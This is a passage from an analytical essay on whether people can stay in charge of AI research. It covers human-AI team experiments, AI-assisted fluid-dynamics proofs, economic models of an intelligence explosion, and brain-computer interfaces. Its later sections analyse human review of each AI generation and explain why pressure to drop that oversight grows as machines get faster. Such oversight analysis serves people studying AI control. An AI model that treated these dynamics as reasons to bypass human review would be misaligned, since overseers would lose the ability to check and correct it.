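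People therefore kept contributing for at least eight years after a machine had beaten the world chess champion, and may have done so for longer. Kevin Kelly wrote in *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014) that in a freestyle event that year, teams of people and computers, called centaurs, won 53 games and computers on their own won 42. This is weak evidence unless we also know how many entrants of each type there were and how strong their programs were.

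Chess programs have since become so strong that it is hard to see what a person could add during a game. The clearest remaining test is correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may use computers. In recent world championship finals, nearly every game has ended in a draw. If some people still had much to add, they should win more often. The draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing, though, since two excellent players will usually draw.

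AI research could go through the same stages much faster, because AI models improve more quickly than chess programs did. But people have an advantage in choosing research projects, because that judgement will be harder for a machine to learn than chess. The rules of chess define winning, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. A choice of research project may take months to pay off, and even then people can disagree about whether it did.

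### Mixed teams in experiments

Results from the best human chess players may not hold for other people or other tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments on a wide range of tasks, all of which appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together.

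On average, people and machines working together did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. The loss relative to the better partner was small but real: 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39, which excludes zero. (A standard deviation measures how much individual results vary.)

The average combines results that differed widely depending on which partner was better and on the type of task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Combinations also did worse than the better partner on tasks that involved making a decision, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, and a little better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. Far fewer experiments tested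 creative tasks, though, and the gain by itself could have been due to chance.

Two of the experiments show that adding people to an AI can either raise or lower accuracy. When the task was identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and the AI 73 percent. Together they reached only 69 percent, so people must have rejected some of the AI's correct answers.

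Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. The bird and hotel experiments fit this explanation. If they are right, people will find it hard to supervise machines that are much better than they are. As AI improves, more tasks will be like spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was more accurate than people.

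But these experiments are a poor model of an AI laboratory. The AI was usually much simpler than today's agents, and it typically gave advice on one question at a time, which a person then accepted or rejected. Few experiments divided the work so that the person and the AI each did what they did best. A researcher who sets a direction and leaves the coding to agents doesn't decide whether to accept each answer. The finding is therefore more relevant to laboratory staff who review individual outputs than to those who choose projects.

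Newer studies with language models point in the same direction. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through written medical cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors gained almost nothing from access to a system that did better than they did. The study doesn't show that hospitals would do better without doctors, because with real patients somebody also has to decide what to ask and what to examine.

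Other studies don't test AI working alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This suggests AI can stand in for a colleague, but we would need a comparison with AI alone to know what the remaining person added.

### Two proofs about fluids

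In autumn 2026, two groups used AI in different ways on nearly the same mathematical problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For decades mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning the equations would produce infinite speeds after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000.

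On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid's flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they put in about 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge (of Anthropic) released a proof that a flow can blow up with no outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI for the proof, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Their result is stronger than the one from OpenAI's agents. It also settles the question those agents answered, because having no force is the case where the force is zero. A computer can check both proofs.

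The evidence doesn't quite show that mathematicians working with AI can solve harder problems than agents working alone. The mathematicians published ten weeks later, with different AI models, and nobody tested whether AI could have done the project without them. The agents may also have had more human help than it appears. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

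If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the most valuable judgement in both cases by finding an approach worth 440 years of labour. OpenAI says its agents found the approach themselves, which, if true, would be much stronger evidence of research taste than Anthropic's next-step test. The computer check can't determine who found the approach, because it only shows that a proof is correct.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI because an agent can confirm that a proof works without asking anybody. AI researchers have no comparable way to confirm that a new model is safe or worth building. People also chose the problem. The Clay Institute marked it as important by offering a million-dollar prize, long before any AI agent could have judged its importance.

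### Labour, judgement and the choice of aims

The evidence is strongest about labour. AI agents already work more hours than people do in OpenAI's research division, and they optimise code for a fixed goal much faster than people can. People still rescue agents when they fail, but the agents need this help less and less. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI.

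Lifland and colleagues' milestone is the point at which a company would prefer AI alone to people alone. Reaching it would settle whether human labour is still needed, but not whether human judgement still helps. The company could still get the best results by using people and AI together, as chess players did in 2005. For judgement, the relevant milestone is when adding the best people to the AI no longer improves the results, which the definition doesn't cover.

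Good researchers still seem to add judgement. Their strong moves usually beat the models' suggestions, and Epoch's staff catch mistakes that the models miss. But Anthropic argues that this may not protect people's role for long. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. So even if Claude never acquired good judgement, a few people could steer far more work than before. Anthropic also thinks judgement might be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did with explaining why jokes are funny.

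The first part of this argument seems right, and it would leave people as drivers, though fewer of them. The second part is more speculative. The figure in the next-step test rose from 51 to 64 percent in only five months, but the test covered small decisions within a single session. Choosing what a laboratory should work on for a year is a much larger decision, with far fewer examples to learn from.

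A laboratory could find out when its staff's judgement stops helping by letting people choose some projects, agents choose others, and both choose the rest together. It would assign the computing power at random and see which of the three groups of projects turned out best. Without such a test, staff who like their jobs will tend to overestimate what they add, and managers in a hurry will tend to underestimate it.

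No test of this kind could settle who should choose the goals. People set the goal in every case here, from the scoring rubric in Anthropic's project to the million-dollar question about fluids. This doesn't show that people choose goals better than machines would, because nobody let the machines choose. It also isn't clear what "better" would mean. A machine might predict what people will want more accurately than they can, but they could still object to having it decide for them.

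So people may still choose the aims even after they have nothing else to add. But choosing the aims makes them drivers only if they can tell whether the machines are following those aims, which again takes judgement. Someone who asked GPT-6 Astra to find out what other models can do would have believed the wrong result if they didn't know enough to check the limit on those models' answers.

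## What waiting for people does to the feedback loop

An AI system that waits for people to judge results and choose aims loses time it could spend developing its successor. How much this matters depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If the feedback is weak, progress will taper off with or without people, but if it is strong, a delay that hardly anyone notices today could become the main limit on how fast AI improves.

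### A model of research

Most attempts to measure the feedback start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it connects the efficiency of AI software, A, with the amount of research labour, L:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant, and ^ marks a power. λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

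Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of progress relative to the level already reached:

growth rate = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, falls as A rises. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. Fields such as computer chips have kept up steady growth only because the number of human researchers kept increasing.

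Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes k × C^λ × A^(λ−β). Better software now has two opposite effects. It adds researchers, which raises the growth rate, and it uses up the easier ideas, which lowers it. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the exponent 1+λ−β is above 1.

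The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when the exponent is. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.6 and the exponent is 1.3, so progress speeds up. If r is 1, growth continues at a steady percentage, and if r is below 1, the growth rate declines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the exponent, so its values aren't comparable with the ones below, although the threshold is 1 for both.

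In this model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. The workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, OpenAI's computers could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers.

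### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, their measure of research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

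Chan and colleagues worked out what these values would mean after full automation. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

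The calculation uses an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the nine doublings become twelve and the 17 months become about 23. That change is modest, but r could be wrong by much more.

Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. Language models, for example, use a technique called residual connections, which came largely from work on image recognition. A broader count might show that research effort grew more slowly, which would make r higher. But computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. Economists have also tested the model mainly on growth of a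 few percent a year, and an explosion would be far outside that range.

### Computing power, data and training time

AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and better software doesn't give them more computers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of a leading laboratory's research spending goes on computing power. In a simple model where labour and computing power each contribute in proportion to their share of spending, extra labour has only a third of the effect it would have if research depended on labour alone. Their estimates of r then fall to between about 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for a software explosion even if research never had to wait for people.

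Much depends on how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because experiments would hold them back. A reader objected that the ratio of labour to computing power had already changed by orders of magnitude without either one becoming a hard limit. The author found this "pretty compelling", but less so if researchers need to experiment on models nearly as large as the best ones, because each experiment would then need more computing power as the models grow. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and better predictions would ease the problem, so Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on computing power as mixed.

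Data could limit progress in some fields but not others. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress beyond 2028. In AI research, an agent can change some code, run it and learn from the result, whereas in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The narrow ones could accelerate by themselves, so an explosion might be well under way inside a laboratory with little sign of it in hospitals and factories.

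Training also takes time. Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining each new model would slow the acceleration without stopping it. In its simulations, an explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. The delay doesn't stop the acceleration because runs can get shorter as algorithms improve. Developers can also keep improving an existing model instead of starting again.

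In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that adding researchers helps only if they can work at the same time without duplicating each other. A robot factory that hired every engineer in the world still wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Many computations in AI research likewise have to wait for earlier ones.

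Trammell adds a ceiling to the standard model, set by how well people or machines can divide up research and recombine the results. Software for coordinating teams of agents raises the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of AI labour, the explosion happens as in the standard model. If it rises more slowly than AI labour but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Nobody has measured which case applies. Identical agents are easy to coordinate, but their shared blind spots limit what extra copies add. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

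### Better machines and cheaper machines

The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and divides AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The paper holds the number of people and the stock of computers fixed.

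In this model, a software explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for its own tasks, but the whole project still waits for the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has less compute for each one. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and both values have to be above 1.

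Tadepalli estimates from recent data that returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The 95 percent intervals, 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, both include values too low for an explosion. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and 49 percent of the runs produced an explosion. In another 37 percent, only efficiency improved too slowly for one. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

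For the capability estimate, Tadepalli ranks research tasks by how long they take a human expert and assumes that AI masters the short ones first. Under this assumption, each time the length of tasks AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work people were still doing. But deciding which project to pursue or whether to trust a result may take an experienced researcher only an hour. If such short decisions are among the last things AI learns to do well, the human share will shrink more slowly than the model implies.

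Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive a better model has to make its developers for progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs. They multiply three effects: that of research effort on algorithms, of algorithms on models, and of models on research effort. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. The third effect is the least known, so they solved for it and found that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

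Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. They get this by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported over the 16 points its models had gained since the release of Claude Code. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold, and even fourfold is probably too high. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect of each extra point is growing, so an acceleration could begin while the average is still below the threshold.

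Passing the threshold might also produce only what they call a growth spurt. AI could get very good at speeding up one part of the software and improve it until little room was left. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Further progress would then depend on the parts that AI was worse at improving, and people might again set the pace.

### Very fast growth and growth to infinity

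If r stays above 1, the standard model implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes only about 19 months in total. On a graph, the curve rises past every finite level as it approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. Hardly anyone thinks this would literally happen. Ord treats the date of the asymptote as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

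Ord also shows that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than the standard model suggests. The equations treat progress as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, each with its own generation time. The argument is short:

1. Each round improves AI by a finite amount, so after any finite number of rounds its level is still finite.
2. To pass every finite level before a certain date, AI therefore has to go through infinitely many rounds before that date.
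3. This is possible only if all the generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
4. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed limit, or the level will settle down however many rounds there are.

The conditions in steps 3 and 4 are together necessary and sufficient. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so there is an asymptote at the end of the fourth year. But the times can approach zero without producing an asymptote. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total eventually exceeds any number of years.

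If generation times shrink too slowly, there is no asymptote, even if each round multiplies AI's abilities by a larger number than the last. There is an asymptote when generation times shrink fast enough and total gains have no upper limit, even if each round adds less than the one before.

However, growth can be extremely fast without any of this. Suppose every generation takes exactly one year and squares the previous level. Starting from 2, the level goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years, and passes 4 billion in the fifth. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level never becomes infinite. Ord thinks an explosion is more likely to take this general form, speeding up without an asymptote.

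Ord also doubts that generation times can approach zero in practice. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes a model good. Better training methods take months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He therefore expects growth to speed up as machines replace people and the generation time falls, then to continue at a very fast but steady rate once the generation time can't fall any further, and finally to level off. The steady phase could still be dangerous, even if AI made research only ten times as fast.

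### When people do a fixed share of the work

Ord doesn't apply the theorem to people, but a human step can keep generation times from approaching zero. The first case to consider is people doing a fixed share of the work, and the second is a step that takes a fixed time.

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, puts Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks into a formula. If people do a share h of the original work at their old speed, and machines do the rest s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

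1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose that 5 percent of the work stays human. If the machines are 10 times as fast as people, the whole process is 6.9 times as fast. If they are 100 times as fast, it is 16.8 times as fast, and however fast they become, it can't be more than 20 times as fast. A small human share could therefore rule out endless acceleration but, like Thorstad's tenfold limit, still allow an explosion.

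The limit of 20 assumes that extra machine work can't make up for scarce human work. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution between tasks. With his main estimate of how easily one kind of research can stand in for another, the limit at 95 percent automation rises from 20 to more than 2,000. A laboratory short of people to choose experiments could run more of them and choose less carefully, but no amount of extra computing can replace a signature that the law requires. The limit of 20 is therefore more realistic where a rule requires a human decision than where human help is merely useful. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly finds that AI's effect on a field depends on how strong the field's bottlenecks are, as well as on the share of tasks AI does and how productive it is at them.

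The limit also disappears if the human share keeps shrinking. Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people, but it can still produce an explosion because their share falls quickly enough. So an intelligence explosion could happen in a laboratory where people work as hard as ever on a smaller and smaller part of the research.

### When people take a fixed time

People could instead review each new generation of AI before it may start building the next. In an invented example, the machines need 12 months for the first generation and half as long for each generation after that. Without review, the first ten generations take just under 24 months, and all the later ones, however many there are, would fit into the roughly 17 hours left before the 24-month mark. Human review would add a fixed one month to each generation.

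| Generation | Machine time | Human step | Human share of the time | Total so far, with people | Total so far, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1 month | 8% | 13 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 1 month | 40% | 26.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 7 | about 6 days | 1 month | 84% | 30.8 months | 23.8 months |
| 10 | about 17 hours | 1 month | 98% | 34 months | 24 months |

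The first ten generations take about 34 months instead of 24, a modest delay. But every generation takes at least a month, so the total time grows without limit as generations are added. Twenty generations take 44 months, and a hundred take more than ten years.

The review limits AI to twelve generations a year, but it doesn't limit how much each one improves. After a year, AI would be about three times as good if each generation were 10 percent better than the last, and about 4,000 times as good if each were twice as good. If the gains keep growing, as in the example where each generation squares the last, growth can still speed up without end.

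The review might even make the gains in each generation larger, because a company that has to wait a month after every generation has a reason to attempt more in each one. People would then make the same number of decisions, but about bigger and less familiar changes, with no more time to understand them. A cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period would avoid this problem, because it limits the gains directly. How much control a human step provides therefore depends on both how often it occurs and how much changes in between. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would provide the first of these.

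Waiting for review also slows each generation by a larger factor as the machines get faster. In the first generation, dropping the review would save one month out of 13. In the tenth, it would make the generation about 44 times as fast. A company or country worried about its rivals would therefore feel the most pressure to drop the review when the machines were most powerful, even if the review had become no slower or worse.

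People could try to keep up by working faster. If review time also halved with each generation, starting from one month, infinitely many generations would again fit into a finite period, 26 months instead of 24. But the tenth review would last less than an hour and a half, and the twentieth about five seconds. Nobody could make a sensible decision about a new form of intelligence in that time. Reviewing only every tenth generation, for example, would cause much less delay, but the other nine would go ahead without anyone's consent.

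A better way to reduce the delay is to keep the machines working during the review. In the table the machines stand idle for a month, but a laboratory could have them prepare the next generation in that time and discard the work if the reviewers refused approval. The delay would then be much smaller. However, the longer the reviewers took, the more work a refusal would discard, and machines that nobody had yet approved would be preparing the next generation.

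The shortages of computing power and training time that would slow an intelligence explosion would also make it easier to keep people in it, because waiting for them would lengthen each cycle by a smaller proportion. If a training run takes three months however good the algorithms are, people can spend most of that time studying the previous model without delaying anything. A one-month review after each run would lengthen the cycle by a third, and that proportion would not grow as the algorithms improved. People would be at the greatest disadvantage if the optimists about software are right and machines can soon improve themselves in days on existing computers.

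The same arithmetic applies to people who merge with machines. If an enhanced researcher did most of their thinking on a computer but still needed a day for the part that happened in their brain, no generation that waited for them could be shorter than a day. That would be about 30 times faster than a month-long review, and perhaps fast enough if training runs took weeks. But it would still be a human step, and as the machine part of the researcher got faster, it would spend more of its time waiting for the brain.

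## Whether brains can be linked or improved fast enough

Merging with machines could keep people in charge only if it made them far more capable before unaided people lost their influence. A link between a brain and a machine could fail to do this because it reads too little from the brain, sends too little into it, or leaves it thinking no faster than before. So far, engineers have made the most progress on reading from the brain.

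### Turning brain signals into words

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses. An electrode close to a neuron can pick up its pulses, and software can learn which patterns go with which intended movements. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the best documented case, a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. Surgeons put four small grids of 64 electrodes each into the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, the system works like this:

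1. The electrodes record the activity of neurons around them.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which English speech sound he is attempting.
3. A language model finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic copy of his old voice can read them out.

The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute. By his own strict ratings, 53 percent of his sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13 percent, and 26 percent were mostly right. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, he reached about 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud, and the system got more than 99 percent of the words right. When he mouthed the words silently, he reached about 50 words per minute, with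 96.5 percent right.

This is an enormous gain for someone who can no longer speak clearly. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, puts typing on a smartphone at 36 words per minute and natural conversation at 160. For a healthy person, the implant would therefore be faster than the thumb typing Musk complains about, but talking to the phone would be almost three times as fast as the implant.

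The system also depends on the man trying to move his mouth. Reading words that people only imagine is harder. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) tested this with three people who had trouble speaking, including the same man. The software got 14 to 33 percent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 26 to 54 percent wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two of the three tried.

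Card and colleagues' participant could also move a cursor by thought, at 2.9 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people reached about 5 bits per second with a mouse on a two-dimensional task, but less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery. The tests differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the mouse is clearly still faster.

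### Where the companies stand

Neuralink has implanted its 1,024-electrode device in more than 30 people. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before a company asks to sell a device. According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), this is the first such trial of an implanted brain-computer interface in the United States. It will enrol people severely paralysed by ALS and follow them for 24 months. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) describes a July video in which a participant steers an electric wheelchair by thought.

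Paradromics began human trials of its implant in 2026. In September the company announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone (Paradromics, 2026). In October the FDA let the company recruit nationwide. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh of 16 electrodes through a blood vessel beside the part of the brain that controls movement. Ten people received the mesh in Synchron's early trials.

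Merge Labs has chosen ultrasound, a less developed technology. It can track blood flow, which rises where neurons have been active. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ultrasound can show details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but that blood flow lags one to two seconds behind the neurons' activity. Systems that use ultrasound to both read and influence the brain are still proofs of concept.

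Ultrasound also passes poorly through bone. *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* (Mineault, 2026) notes that researchers have tried the method on people during surgery and on a patient whose skull implant lets the sound through. Contrast agents or gene therapy might eventually let ultrasound detect neural activity directly, without waiting for blood flow to change. Despite the obstacles, investors gave the startup Bridge Neurotech $13.5 million in October 2026 for an ultrasound interface that needs no surgery (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*).

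All the trials listed in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* are for people with disabilities, as are Synchron's and Paradromics'. The trials measure how much of a lost ability an implant restores. No trial has shown that an implant can make a healthy person better at thinking, learning or research. A company that wanted to test this would have to persuade regulators that the possible benefit justified brain surgery on a healthy person.

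### Putting information in

A device sends information into the brain by passing small currents through its electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants do this in the inner ear and let many deaf people follow speech. Engineers have had less success with sight. Zheng and Meister point out that after decades of work on implants in the eye, every recipient was still legally blind (*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, 2024). A newer chip has since helped some patients read letters again. Neuralink has put a visual implant into a blind cat and is planning a human trial.

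*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) examines whether a device could write a skill into the brain the way a computer copies a file. A pianist's pattern of brain activity would help a beginner only if it suited the beginner's hands, muscles, hearing and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang expects brain stimulation to speed up practice but not replace it.

Jiang leaves open whether abstract knowledge, which matters more to an AI researcher, would be easier to transfer. Bostrom gave a reason for doubt in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. A device that wrote ideas directly into a brain would first have to learn how that brain represents them.

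### Ten bits per second

Even perfect electrodes would not make the brain itself faster. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, enough to pick one option from 1,024 equally likely ones each second.

Their simplest example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the rate is

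2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

To test whether slow fingers are the main limit on how fast people process information, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record attempt, the solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second without needing to move his hands quickly. He then took about as long to solve the cube as he had spent studying it. If his hands had been the main limit, solving it should have taken much longer than studying it.

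Memory champions work at similar rates. One memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second, and another memorised a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second. The eyes can take in more than a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives.

Ten bits per second is a typical figure, but estimates vary. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. Some of this variation comes from how researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites one estimate of 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and another of about 13 for the words. Even 50 bits per second would be very slow for a computer.

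Critics mostly object to what the number leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright when they walk or stumble. For conscious tasks, though, he called the argument "pretty airtight". In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop if shown a picture of a cat and the right hoop if shown a dog. The decision takes one bit, but the aiming, the throwing and the fun involve far more information. The example supports building high-resolution links, as Angle's company, Paradromics, advocates, but it isn't evidence that such a link would help anyone decide faster.

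Jiang points out that all the measurements behind the estimate come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that people never express. Nobody knows how fast such a stream would be. If it exists, a device could tap it, but Jiang notes that people also mentally prepare words they never say and actions they decide against. The person would have to confirm a signal before software could treat it as an instruction, which would take time.

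People may need to communicate very little to steer AI research in any case. In the hypothetical laboratory where the staff pick five of the agents' proposals each month, suppose there are 300 to choose from. There are about 20 billion ways to pick five, so specifying a choice takes about 34 bits. At 10 bits per second, the staff could communicate the month's research direction in under four seconds, once they knew which five to pick.

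But a person has to think about the proposals more or less one at a time. People at a party can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the slowness would be less puzzling if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second. An implant that made this possible would greatly help anyone supervising a thousand agents. But neuroscientists don't know why the brain is limited to one train of thought, so they can't tell engineers what to change.

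### Whether a faster link would help

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a faster connection to the brain would do little for healthy people because the brain's own processing is the bottleneck. The eyes already deliver more data than the brain can make sense of, and a new cable wouldn't speed up the work of interpreting it. He added that people can get most of the benefits of an implant from a device outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding. Zheng and Meister likewise say that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant.

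The best reply is that a link could add processing as well as data. The two halves of the brain exchange signals through about 200 million nerve fibres, and people don't experience this as one half receiving information from the other. Kurzweil hopes artificial neurons could connect to the brain in the same way. If they did, part of the thinking would happen outside the biological brain, so the brain's speed would no longer limit the whole process.

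This reply shows that the bottleneck isn't a law of nature, but the connection it describes is very different from any existing device. The fibres between the brain's halves outnumber the electrodes on Neuralink's implant by almost 200,000 to one. They also grew along with the brain that uses them, whereas an adult would have to learn to use an artificial addition. Nobody knows how long that would take or whether it would work at all.

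Suppose a researcher supervises 1,000 AI agents, and each writes a 500-word report every day. An ordinary home internet connection could deliver those 500,000 words in a fraction of a second, but a person who reads 250 words per minute would need more than 33 hours to read them. If seeing the words takes a fifth of that time and understanding them takes the rest, a faster channel by itself could cut the total only to about 27 hours.

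| How the researcher gets the reports | Time needed for one day's reports |
|---|---|
| Reading them all on a screen | 33 hours |
| Instant delivery to the brain, with understanding at normal speed | 27 hours |
| Instant delivery, with understanding twice as fast | 13 hours |
| Reading on a screen the 5 percent that an AI picks out | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Even with instant delivery, the researcher would have to understand the reports more than three times as fast as normal to finish them in an eight-hour day, and would have no time left to act on them. Adding another thousand agents would double the required speed.

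Letting an AI choose the reports saves far more time than the implant, and needs no surgery. But the researcher would then depend on the AI to recognise what matters, as Piper's imagined head of research does. A link would remove that dependence only if it made people understand more, which current implants aren't designed to do.

### Copying a brain

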